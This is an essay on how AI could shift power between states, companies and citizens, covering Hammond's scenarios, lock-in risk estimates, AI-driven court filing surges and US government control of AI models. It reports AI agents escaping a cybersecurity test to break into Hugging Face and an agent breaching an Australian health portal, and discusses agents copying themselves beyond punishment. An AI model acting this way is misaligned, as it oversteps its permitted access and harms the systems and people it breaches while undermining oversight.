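This resembles Hammond's AI Leviathan. Hammond's first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation calls it "a global singleton", a single authority with no superior or rival, which keeps order through a Chinese-style panopticon and a social credit system that rewards or punishes people for their behaviour. Hammond's airport example suggests why frightened people might accept such surveillance, but Hammond does not explain how a single authority would come to run it worldwide. The United States and China could each build an AI Leviathan and remain enemies.

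Many such states could become one through conquest. No empire has come close to ruling the world, according to 80,000 Hours. The British Empire at its height covered about a quarter of the world's land and people. In the mid-1980s about a third of humanity lived under communist governments, but these did not obey a single ruler. A large enough lead in AI might let one state dominate the rest, perhaps just by threatening them.

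Countries might also unite voluntarily out of fear. In a post on Econlib (2008), Caplan worried that exaggerated fears of disaster could be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. Bostrom's argument for worldwide monitoring is the kind of proposal Caplan has in mind. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a serious risk but thinks strong international institutions may be needed to control dangerous technologies, and is unsure how to weigh the two. The answer depends partly on what such an institution does, because one that inspects large data centres is much less useful to a dictator than one with its own army and access to everybody's messages.

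Lock-in could also happen in a single country. MacAskill notes that a country could impose an AGI-enforced constitution on its own people and keep it indefinitely if it maintained a stable share of world power. This is probably more likely than a global dictatorship because it doesn't require conquering the world. But rivals could still attack the country's systems, smuggle in information or overtake it technologically, unless defence had become much easier than attack.

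### Could AI make dictators less secure?

Scott Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents can operate across borders, so even a powerful security agency is exposed to hackers and hostile agents abroad. A state can threaten or imprison people, but an AI agent has no fear of prison and may be able to copy itself or move elsewhere. It also only imitates loyalty to a party or nation. Authoritarian governments often justify their rule through economic growth, but if AI provides that growth by replacing workers, the government will have more unemployed and angry citizens to manage.

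Hacking is a real danger to an AI-backed dictatorship, and relying on fewer models increases that danger, because one flaw could expose every robot running the same software.

Veitch's points about fear and loyalty are weaker. Rulers need threats and ideology because people have interests of their own. An AI system that reliably did what its ruler wanted would need neither fear nor loyalty. The ruler could also test it in thousands of staged coups before giving it any weapons, which would be impossible with a general. Obedient robots could suppress riots by the unemployed. Veitch expects AI to develop in ways that leave nobody able to align or punish it, but he mostly asserts this.

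Veitch disagrees with Finnveden and colleagues mainly about alignment. If rulers can make AI reliably obedient, most of Veitch's argument fails, except the part about hacking. If they cannot, a permanent dictatorship is unlikely to stay in human hands. A dictator may be in the most danger when AI is already powerful enough to overthrow the regime but the ruler cannot yet check what it will do. If a regime did lose control of its army to AI, its people might be no freer than before, and Veitch thinks democracies cannot control autonomous AI either.

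### Would an unopposed state stagnate?

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that has crushed society has little incentive to keep building state capacity, which is another reason to doubt that a despotism would remain strong. In the made-up example, the despotic state's capacity settled at 0.4, compared with 1 for the free state.

Cheap AI would weaken this prediction. Suppose AI reduces the marginal cost of building state capacity in the example from $0.5 + i$ to $0.1 + i$, and nothing else changes. When society has no power, a little extra capacity is worth $1 - s$ to the elite, which has to invest 0.1 to replace what decays. State capacity therefore settles where

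$$1 - s = 0.1 + 0.1, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 0.8$$

The despotic state now has twice as much capacity as before, and its elite wins 98% of contests instead of 82%. It still has less capacity than the free state, so Acemoglu and Robinson's ranking holds, but the elite of a state this strong has little to fear from the people.

In this example, society still loses all its power even if citizens get AI as cheap as the state's. Starting from the old despotic outcome, society gains a little power at first, but it still faces the extra difficulty of organising from a low base. The state grows faster, and society soon drops back to zero. If AI also removed that extra difficulty, the power of both sides would grow until it reached 1. Tools that help people form their first organisations would therefore be more useful to them than tools that make existing organisations cheaper to run, although a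 regime would presumably try hardest to block the tools for forming new ones.

The model seems to give more reason for hope when its players are patient, because then only the inclusive state survives. A ruler who expected to live forever might be very patient. But citizens would have to be patient too, and keep rebuilding their organisations through generations of defeat. The model also assumes that they can always rebuild, whereas a regime with advanced surveillance might arrest anyone who tried.

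The basic model leaves out foreign rivals as well. A stagnant despotism is in danger if its neighbours are improving, which is why Caplan's dilemma matters. With no foreign rivals, a world government could stagnate safely. It would need only enough capacity to stop anyone from organising against it, and AI could probably maintain that capacity with few resources.

### What the probability estimates are worth

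Caplan gave his estimate in 2008. The 80,000 Hours estimate comes from a profile written around 2024.

| Estimate | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government appears within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more | 5% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Caplan | The same, if the number of countries falls to one | 25% |
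| 80,000 Hours | Someone uses technology to entrench totalitarian rule within roughly a century | About 0.3% |

Almost all of the risk in Caplan's estimate comes from countries merging. His figures are consistent only if he put the chance of the world ending up with one country at about 20% or less. AI plays almost no part in the estimate. The technology he singled out was genetic screening for personality, which would lower it to 3% if parents could choose freely and raise it to 10% if governments regulated screening extensively. Caplan said the exercise involved "guesswork" and wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

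80,000 Hours estimated the risk at about 0.3% by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that somebody then tries, and a 5% chance that they succeed. Doubling each guess would raise the result eightfold, to 2.5%. If the 0.3% risk recurred in every century, it would add up to about 3% over 1,000 years. The closeness of that figure to Caplan's 5% means little, because the two estimates cover different events and the danger from AI is unlikely to be the same in every century.

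In 2025, MacAskill estimated that the variance in how good the long-run future could be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. This estimate is broader than the risk of lasting dictatorship because it also includes good forms of lock-in.

These numbers can't be calculated from a track record. Historians have only a handful of totalitarian regimes to study, nearly all from the past hundred or so years, and none had AGI or ruled the world. The figures are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. For example, 80,000 Hours gives a would-be permanent dictator only a 5% chance of success, partly because it expects the rest of the world to fight back. Anyone who doubts that has reason to choose a higher number.

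## Could AI leave the state too weak to govern?

Hammond's default forecast is that the US government will break up or retreat to a few core tasks if it adapts to AI as slowly as it usually adapts to change. Private bodies would take over security, regulation and other public functions, an outcome Hammond calls techno-feudalism. This is nearly the opposite of the very capable state that a centuries-long dictatorship would need. On the corridor's chart, it would be a move towards the absent Leviathan, although some private neighbourhoods might be very well run.

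### Government as a way to avoid bargaining

In the second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond starts from Coase's idea that companies hire staff where the transaction costs of using contractors are high, and argues that governments exist for similar reasons. Private builders could supply roads, but the people with a stake in where a road runs are so numerous that they would never finish negotiating. Governments also set time zones and units of measurement so that people don't have to negotiate them. Governments grew as industrial society became more complicated, because there was more to negotiate.

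Suppose a factory's night shift keeps 1,000 households awake. Each household would pay $50 a year for quiet, and the factory could provide it for $20,000 a year, so a deal would create $30,000 of benefit. But if reaching and policing the deal costs $40 per household, the $40,000 total exceeds the benefit. The council can instead ban night noise for $5,000 a year. If each household then gets an AI agent that negotiates for it for $1, the private deal becomes the cheaper option.

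| Made-up case | Cost of a private deal | Cost of a public rule | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $40,000 | $5,000 | Public rule |
| Only the households and the factory use AI | $1,000 | $5,000 | Private deal |
| The council uses AI too | $1,000 | $500 | Public rule |

A private deal can also be more precise than a ban. Bullock and colleagues point out that regulators often have only all-or-nothing tools, whereas AI agents could gather information, negotiate and enforce more detailed terms, such as quiet on weeknights only.

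Easier bargaining still leaves the problems of free-riding and enforcement. If its neighbours pay the factory, a household that refuses will sleep just as well as they do, so each household has a reason to hold out. The agents could agree that nobody pays unless 95% sign, but everyone would still prefer to be in the other 5%. If the factory breaks its promise, the households will need a court. National defence has the same free-rider problem on a much larger scale, and Hammond accepts that defence and basic law are close to pure public goods.

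The argument so far implies that the state will shrink, not that it will become weak. A state becomes weak only when it can no longer do things it is still trying to do. A city that stops licensing taxis can still collect taxes and enforce court orders.

### Lie detectors, airports and taxis

Hammond's forecast depends on the middle row of the table, where AI spreads faster outside government than inside it. Some evidence supports this. Engin and colleagues write that public institutions often lack the knowledge and infrastructure to use AI while private companies adopt it readily, and only about half of the AI uses the US government listed in 2025 had reached even the pilot stage. The government may get the best models first, but that doesn't mean it will use them. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can give it up to 30 days with a new model before their own trusted partners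 get access, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

Hammond also expects constitutional rights to push the most invasive monitoring into private hands. Suppose AI made lie detectors 99.999% reliable. The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination would let a defendant refuse the test, but most private organizations don't have to respect that right. Federal law does stop employers from requiring lie detector tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it once employers could run the test on a secret recording of an employee's face.

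This is a good account of where the monitoring would happen, but the state could still obtain the results. American agencies already buy location data that they might need a warrant to demand. If they can buy lie detector results too, private monitoring will make the state stronger.

Hammond's third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation uses airports to show that people accept intrusive rule by private organisations. Passengers put up with face scanners and pat-downs because they want to fly. An airport works like a landlord, employs many outside contractors and can exclude anyone who refuses its terms. Hammond thinks private organisations are often easier to trust than governments, because they have reputations to protect, face competition and are bound by contracts, and because people who dislike their terms can leave.

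American airport security is an odd example, however, because it moved from private to public control. Private contractors screened passengers until 2001, when Congress responded to the September 11 attacks by creating a federal agency to do it. Competition is also weak when a city has only one airport.

Ride-sharing is a better example. Cities used to license taxis and set their fares. Apps such as Uber then connected riders and drivers directly, and replaced much of the licensing with tracking and ratings. Hammond reports that taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. But in 2018 New York capped the number of app-based cars and ordered its taxi commission to set minimum pay for their drivers. The city lost control of the market for several years and then regained much of it, which is closer to the Red Queen effect than to feudalism.

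### Hammond's timeline

Hammond published the third essay in September 2023 and offered its timeline as informed speculation. It assumes that the US government hardly changes.

Between 2024 and 2027, AI comes to write the vast majority of what is online. News companies and Hollywood turn against it, while other businesses use it to automate paperwork. Several weakly capable AI agents leak onto the internet and infect computers, and countries rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications.

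By 2029 developers can build an AI that matches people on most tasks. Office jobs disappear faster, and AI lobbyists flood Congress with emails and with calls in the local dialect of each member's district. The federal government requires the most powerful models to pass safety tests. These models prove easy to control, so attention moves to the smaller agents that more and more people can run.

The state begins to fail between 2032 and 2035. Applications for new drugs pile up at the federal regulator, and individual states pass laws to bypass the agency. Accountants use AI to complicate their clients' taxes, so the IRS audits a shrinking share of returns. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and people take their disputes to private AI arbitrators that can read terabytes of evidence in an afternoon. Consumers trust private AI inspection services more than federal inspectors.

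Robots become cheap in the late 2030s. Families leave public schools for AI tutors, and neighbourhoods buy drones and facial recognition cameras. The federal government does little except manage contracts.

In Hammond's scenario, many cities reincorporate in the 2040s as company towns with checkpoints at their borders. Internet providers decide which AI systems may run. America would be a failed state if not for its scattered private jurisdictions. Around 2045, engineers in a free city in California prepare to switch on a superintelligence, and no government is left that could stop them. This ending is why Hammond worries about weak government. AI might destroy the institutions people rely on before it becomes dangerous enough that they need them most.

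### The timeline after three years

Most of these dates are still in the future, but some predictions can already be checked. The copyright fight began on schedule, with The New York Times suing OpenAI in December 2023 and Disney and Universal suing the image generator Midjourney in 2025. This was an easy prediction, since Hollywood's writers were already on strike, partly over AI, when Hammond made it. The flood of synthetic content is well under way but not complete. The marketing firm Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI was writing about half of new web articles.

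In July 2026, OpenAI agents got loose during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hammond had imagined leaked software spreading by itself, whereas these agents belonged to the company that was testing them.

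Hammond expected the US government to intervene in the release of powerful models between 2028 and 2031, but it intervened in June 2026. He expected courts to be overloaded in the early 2030s, and the first signs appeared by 2025. The United States has not nationalised computing, and private companies still own the large data centres there.

Hammond's prediction that alignment would get "easier with scale" has held up worst so far, though he placed it around 2030, so it could still come true. It has some support, because large models generally follow everyday instructions better than small ones. But a more capable agent also has more ways to pursue its goals, including ways its developer has forbidden. For example, a chatbot from 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, however badly it was aligned.

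This mistake affects the rest of the timeline. If the biggest models had been easy to control, governments would have had less reason to interfere with the companies that make them. In Hammond's timeline, the state fades away partly because nothing alarms governments enough to make them act.

### When a lawsuit costs almost nothing to write

Courts and agencies have always relied on the effort it takes to complain. AI removes much of that effort for the complainant, but an official still has to read the complaint.

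Suppose somebody could win $10,000 in an American federal court, where the filing fee is $405. A lawyer would charge $3,000. Ignoring the person's own time, suing makes sense only if the chance of winning is at least

$$\frac{3{,}000 + 405}{10{,}000} \approx 34\%$$

If AI drafts the papers for $20, the threshold falls to about 4%. Many more weak claims become worth filing, but so do strong claims by people who could never have afforded $3,000, so a flood of lawsuits is not simply a nuisance.

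Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, looked for this effect in more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving people representing themselves stayed at about 11% for two decades, even during the Great Recession, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, in about 2.8 million filings. People without lawyers filed 41,490 cases in 2025 and accounted for 59% of the growth in civil lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*.

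Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, since everyone got access to chatbots at the same time and there is no unaffected group to compare with. But their evidence makes it likely. Growth was concentrated in cases that mainly require a well-organised story, such as consumer credit disputes and foreclosures, and there was almost no growth in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, and it wrongly flagged only one of the 800 it checked from before chatbots were available.

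The burden on judges has grown faster than the number of cases. Each motion, response, order or hearing adds an entry to a case's docket, the court's running record. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more entries in their first 180 days than before AI, and were not finishing sooner. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Shah and Levy compare the courts with *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that temporarily closed to submissions in 2023 when AI-written stories swamped it, but a court cannot stop accepting filings.

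It is less clear that the new litigants benefit. Levy told MLex (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*) that people without lawyers still very rarely win. Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of their cases, but MLex cites other data suggesting that judges dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often. Quality is worth tracking because the arithmetic above implies that it should fall. State courts, which handle over 90% of American civil cases and have simpler rules, may be under even more pressure.

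Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has had a similar surge in applications. It used to receive 30,000 to 31,000 a year, but by May 2026 its president, Adam Hatcher, expected 53,000 to 54,000 for the financial year, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm* (2026). In an earlier speech, reported in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, Hatcher said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the main cause, and pointed to the AI-style language in the applications.

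AI probably does not explain the whole increase in the tribunal's cases. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases use AI, according to the tribunal's early research. The extra cases make up roughly 42% of the new total. If dismissal cases are typical, AI could account for the whole increase only if almost none of the applicants who used it would have applied without it, or if many applicants hid their use. The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) also mentions tight budgets, several unusually large cases and a court ruling that created about 1,400 extra decisions. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* reports similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority.

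In the corridor's terms, part of this is good news, because being able to write a proper claim gives a sacked worker more power. But that gain becomes a loss if the queue of claims grows so long that the claim is worthless, because then neither the worker nor the employer can rely on the law.

The Fair Work Commission is responding with its own AI. It is building a tool that checks workplace agreements for problems before a tribunal member decides on them, and it is considering an AI voice agent for its helpline. It is also testing a scheme in which staff contact both sides within 14 days to try to settle the dispute informally. Early results suggest that this can resolve many cases quickly. So the state can keep up in principle, but this tribunal has to do so with falling funding, which is how the vicious circle of poor service and shrinking support begins.

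Tax schemes could overload the state in the same way. An American partnership pays no income tax itself and passes its profits on to its partners, which may be other partnerships, so an auditor may have to trace money through many layers. This was a problem before AI. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the number of large partnerships had grown by almost 600% between 2002 and 2019, while the IRS audited fewer than 0.5% of them. Only rich people can afford such arrangements now, but AI could design them for less wealthy people, such as dentists. AI could also help auditors untangle these arrangements in minutes, if the IRS had the software and the staff to pursue what they found. A political decision cut the agency's workforce by about a quarter in early 2025.

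Hammond thinks the main obstacle for American agencies is procedure. Reforms have to get past court challenges, the Senate filibuster, slow purchasing rules and opposition from public sector unions. Countries where ministers have more direct control could reorganise faster. That seems right, but the same procedures can also slow down a president who wants to use AI against opponents.

### Are AI companies part of society?

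Acemoglu and Robinson's model has only two players, the state and society. An AI company is not part of the state, so it would have to count as society. But a company answers to its investors and customers, and citizens cannot vote out its chief executive. Engin and colleagues observe that large technology companies now do things that the state or civic groups used to do, such as setting the rules of public debate, largely without a democratic mandate.

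The companies may be better understood as owners of a capacity that both the state and society rent. The made-up Country B has a society at 0.30 and a state at 0.60, which puts it on course for the inclusive outcome. A single AI company could push it to any of the model's three outcomes.

| What the company does in Country B | Society's power | State capacity | Where the country ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
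| Stays out | 0.30 | 0.60 | Inclusive |
| Lends 0.20 to society | 0.50 | 0.60 | Inclusive |
| Lends 0.20 to the state | 0.30 | 0.80 | Despotic |
| Withdraws 0.50 that the state had been renting | 0.30 | 0.10 | Weak |

Hammond foresees the dependence behind the table's last row. In the late 2030s of the timeline, the remaining state capacity relies heavily on private companies, and the US government can't build even its own cloud computing system. A state can look strong while most of its capacity belongs to a supplier. The table leaves out the supplier's own aims and the possibility that the state will simply give the supplier orders.

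Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in 2026 over limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion. In March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

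Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The full court may still overturn the appeals ruling, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

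Both sides have a serious argument. Voters choose the government, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the armed forces may use their equipment. The judges' fear is also the problem in the table's last row. On the other side, the law lets agencies buy personal data without a warrant, so "all lawful uses" permits a lot, and Anthropic's contract would have added limits that the law did not.

One company's refusal, though, protects citizens only if its rivals insist on the same limits. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company that refuses is in a position similar to General Xu's at Tiananmen. His refusal changed nothing because other commanders carried out the order.

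### The state can still give orders

The events of June 2026 are the strongest evidence that the state is not fading. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed the order that created the 30-day reviews. The order described the reviews as voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access to both models until July 1.

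OpenAI adjusted quickly, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. On the day of the limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from Hammond's own think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the order had really created an involuntary system of preapproval. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described power as shifting from the technology companies to the government.

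In October, Adam Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare (Conner, 2026). The label is fair, because a company that has watched the government take down a rival's best product will treat a request as an order, whatever the document is called. Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, so the two sources are not independent.

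Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified, but objects that Congress never authorised the system and the public cannot read its rules. In theory, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real motive for pulling Anthropic's models was the administration's feud with the company, but offers no proof. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration relies on executive discretion in the same way when it governs generally.

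Citizens had little say in any of this. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to see the government's framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The lawsuit is an example of society, in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, acting separately from both the companies and the state. This is a good reason to treat AI companies as a third actor alongside the state and society.

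None of this shows that the American state is capable in every way. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone, from infrastructural power, which is their ability to carry out decisions throughout a society. Taking two models offline required a great deal of despotic power but very little infrastructural power, because Anthropic is a single company that is easy to find. Auditing millions of AI-written tax returns requires infrastructural power, as does running courts on time, and a government that can shut down a laboratory could easily lack it.

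The state's power over AI laboratories has limits too. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off a service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

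Most governments have no leading AI laboratory to command. In June 2026 an agent from the American company OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia has courts, police and a competent civil service, but its government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

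This is a loss of legibility, and new laws alone would not fix it. Engin and colleagues point out that a regulator can require a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it is. They think the problem is worst in poorer countries, which depend on foreign infrastructure and face companies with far more technical and legal resources. If AI produces absent Leviathans, they are more likely to appear in these countries than in the United States.

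### Would private jurisdictions last?

The best objection to Hammond's third essay is in the second. Hammond was an anarchist as a teenager, but came to think that a world of small, competing jurisdictions would "quickly snap back" to one of centralised governments. Some jurisdictions would conquer their neighbours, and others would merge, harmonise their laws and sign treaties to avoid being conquered. This happened to Europe's small kingdoms and principalities around the time printing spread, when those that built armies and tax offices forced the rest to do the same.

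Large states can defend themselves at a lower cost per person. Suppose an air defence system costs $1 billion a year and can protect either a city or a country. Each resident of a private city of 100,000 would pay $10,000 a year, while each resident of a country of 100 million would pay $10. Robert Nozick reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that private protection companies competing in one area will fight until one wins, divide up the territory or agree on a common judge, and that any of these outcomes produces something very like a state.

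Hammond allows an exception for "dramatic technological change", and AI might provide it. If cheap drones and automated factories let a small city defend itself, it could stay independent even next to a much larger power. But the larger power would have more drones and factories. Hammond's own timeline does not rely on the exception, since strong states in it use AI to conquer their failed neighbours by the 2040s.

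The return of an effective state might not be quick, however. Somalia went about two decades without an effective central government after 1991, and no neighbour annexed it. A conqueror has to want the territory and be able to hold it, and a poor country full of militias is an unattractive target. A rich company town with its own computing cluster would be more tempting.

The federal government is the most obvious power that could take over an American town. In Hammond's timeline, it still has an army, which spends nearly all its time on internal threats, so the private cities survive only as long as that army lets them. A president who could no longer collect taxes properly would have a strong reason to take over the places where the money was. The shutdown in June 2026 suggests that Washington would try this before the 2040s. It also fits Hammond's prediction that governments will be tempted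 to clamp down once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty.

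## What could free societies do to stay free?

Writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond imagines x-ray glasses that see through walls and clothing. A society could respond in three ways: change its norms, adapt by lining its walls with lead, or ban the glasses and enforce the ban. Hammond argues that countries usually mix the three, as the United States did after September 11.

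People could also simply agree to leave the glasses in a drawer, but that agreement would not last.

### Why voluntary restraint fails

Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Bea, each start with a well-being of 3. Each gains 1 by spying on the other and loses 3 if the other spies on her. In each cell of the table, Ann's result comes first.

| | Bea leaves the glasses off | Bea wears them |
|---|---|---|
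| **Ann leaves the glasses off** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann wears them** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bea does, Ann is better off by 1 if she wears the glasses, and the same is true for Bea. So both wear them and end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. People in small communities often escape such dilemmas by punishing cheaters, but these glasses look like ordinary ones, so nobody knows whom to punish.

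Each of Hammond's three responses changes a number in the table. If norms shift until being seen lowers a neighbour's total by only 1, both neighbours can wear the glasses and still have 3. If each spends 0.5 on lead lining that blocks the view, both have 2.5. A ban works if the expected fine is more than 1. If inspectors catch one offender in twenty, the fine has to exceed 20, which is nearly seven times what either neighbour had to begin with. If they catch half, a fine of just over 2 is enough, but a society that relied on enforcement alone would then need inspectors who know a lot about what goes on in people's homes.

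Changing norms so that exposure is less embarrassing takes few resources, and for nudity it might work. It is a poor answer to a government that knows everyone's politics, because the government can put people in prison, which is a greater harm than embarrassment. The science fiction writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that exposure is tolerable if citizens can watch the powerful too. Estonia does a little of this by letting citizens look up online, for much of their personal data, which agencies have viewed it. If citizens become transparent but the state does not, new norms just make it easier for the state to dominate them.

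### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that developers should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He called this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include better air filtration against pandemics and software with mathematically proven security. One of his reasons is political. Where defence is easy, people can live safely without a powerful protector. Like Hammond, he cites mountainous Switzerland as an example.

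In the corridor's terms, defensive technology mainly strengthens society and also removes an excuse for strengthening the state. If a lone attacker cannot do much harm, frightened voters have less reason to accept checkpoints in every park. Hammond thinks accelerating defensive AI "may be our best hope" of making adaptation easier than enforcement.

Most of the evidence so far comes from cybersecurity, and it is discouraging. In *The Narrow Path*, the Center for Humane Technology's 2025 interview with Hammond, co-host Aza Raskin points out that American infrastructure stayed vulnerable as it went online because companies had little incentive to protect it. Raskin expects investors to neglect defences against AI in the same way and wants public money for them. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests projects this money could fund, including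 security features built into chips and a national effort to rewrite existing software so that it can be proved secure.

A bigger difficulty is that many tools can be used for both good and harm. A model that finds holes in software helps whoever uses it first. Encryption protects a dissident from the secret police, but it also protects a tax evader from the tax office, so a country that adopts such defenses could end up with a state that can't govern. Buterin's approach can partly avoid this by favoring tools that can't be used to attack, such as air filters. For tools that can be used either way, it helps if defenders get them first, since a defender who gets a new model a month early can fix many holes.

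Hammond values open models as a check on monopoly by the state or a few companies, but he opposes publishing every powerful model immediately. If attackers benefit before defences are ready, he argues, the resulting fear could produce the AI Leviathan that open-source enthusiasts dread. Aguirre is more sceptical of open models. He notes that users can strip the safeguards out of a published model, and that free alternatives never ended the dominance of Microsoft, Apple and Google in operating systems.

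### Letting the state see only what it needs

Privacy-enhancing technologies let someone use data without seeing all of it. Bullock and colleagues want them as a counterweight to AI surveillance but do not explain how a government would use them. In 2020, Andrew Trask and colleagues described a helpful framework called structured transparency, which aims to let a particular piece of information reach a particular person for a particular purpose, and nothing else.

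In a hypothetical city, cameras record 200,000 cars a day while the police are looking for 50 stolen ones. An ordinary system stores every number plate with a time and place, so any officer with a password can find out who parks outside a mosque, a union office or a lover's flat. A system built for structured transparency would have five parts.

- The software compares the plates with the list of stolen cars while both are encrypted, so neither the police nor the camera company sees the other's data (input privacy).
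- The police receive only the matches, say 12 cars, and the system deletes the other 199,988 records (output privacy).
- Every plate on the list carries a digital signature that ties it to a real theft report (input verification).
- An outside auditor can check that the cameras ran the approved program and no other (output verification).
- Changing the rules takes two digital keys, one held by the police and one by a court (flow governance).

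The police still find the stolen cars, so the state keeps nearly all the useful capacity, and people can still go to a meeting without the police knowing. Few other proposals preserve both state capacity and privacy this well.

AI could extend the idea to less structured information, such as private messages. A human investigator who reads a suspect's messages cannot forget the irrelevant ones. An AI system could read all the messages, report only whether they contain evidence of the crime named in the warrant, and then delete everything. However, a court would have to trust the model's judgment. Scanning everybody's messages this way would also produce mostly false alarms, because very few people have committed the crime.

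These privacy tools can't stop a government from choosing a bad purpose. If the court signs whatever the police submit, officers can add 300 protesters' cars to the list and the system will find them just as reliably. The tools might even make mass monitoring more acceptable by making it feel harmless. They are still worth having, because a curious officer can't abuse the system without a corrupt court, and each signature leaves evidence. But a government has to agree to use them, and usually someone has to force it to.

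### Legal limits

Laws can forbid officials from using a power they have. This restrains the state directly and protects society's ability to organise. Several governments adopted such limits in 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Took effect | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's list of banned practices | 2025 | Social scoring, predicting crimes from profiling alone, and most live facial recognition by police in public places | National security uses and searches of recorded footage |
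| Virginia's law on number-plate cameras | 2025 | How long police may keep the records (21 days) and what they may use them for | Searches without a warrant |
| Montana's law on data purchases | 2025 | Agencies buying sensitive personal data to avoid getting a warrant | Purchases by federal agencies |
| California's law on police reports | 2026 | Reports drafted by AI, which police must label, with the first draft kept | The use of AI in the investigation itself |
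| Texas's AI governance act | 2026 | Social scoring by government, and some biometric identification without consent | Identification that does not infringe a constitutional right |

Montana's law matters most for the balance of power, because it closes the loophole that lets American agencies buy data they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. But Montana has only about 1.1 million people, and its law does not bind the federal immigration agents whose purchases have caused the most alarm. Congress has passed nothing similar, and in 2025 the House voted to block states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

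Hungary has tested the European ban. In March 2025 its parliament allowed Pride marches to be prohibited and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. In June more than 100,000 people marched through Budapest, and the police later said they would not act against participants. The AI Act alone did not stop the government from threatening to use the technology. The size of the crowd probably protected the marchers more, since fining that many people would have been politically disastrous, but the legal dispute gave them a good argument. Acemoglu and Robinson would expect this, since they trust organised people more than well-designed rules.

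### Human approval and AI that obeys the law

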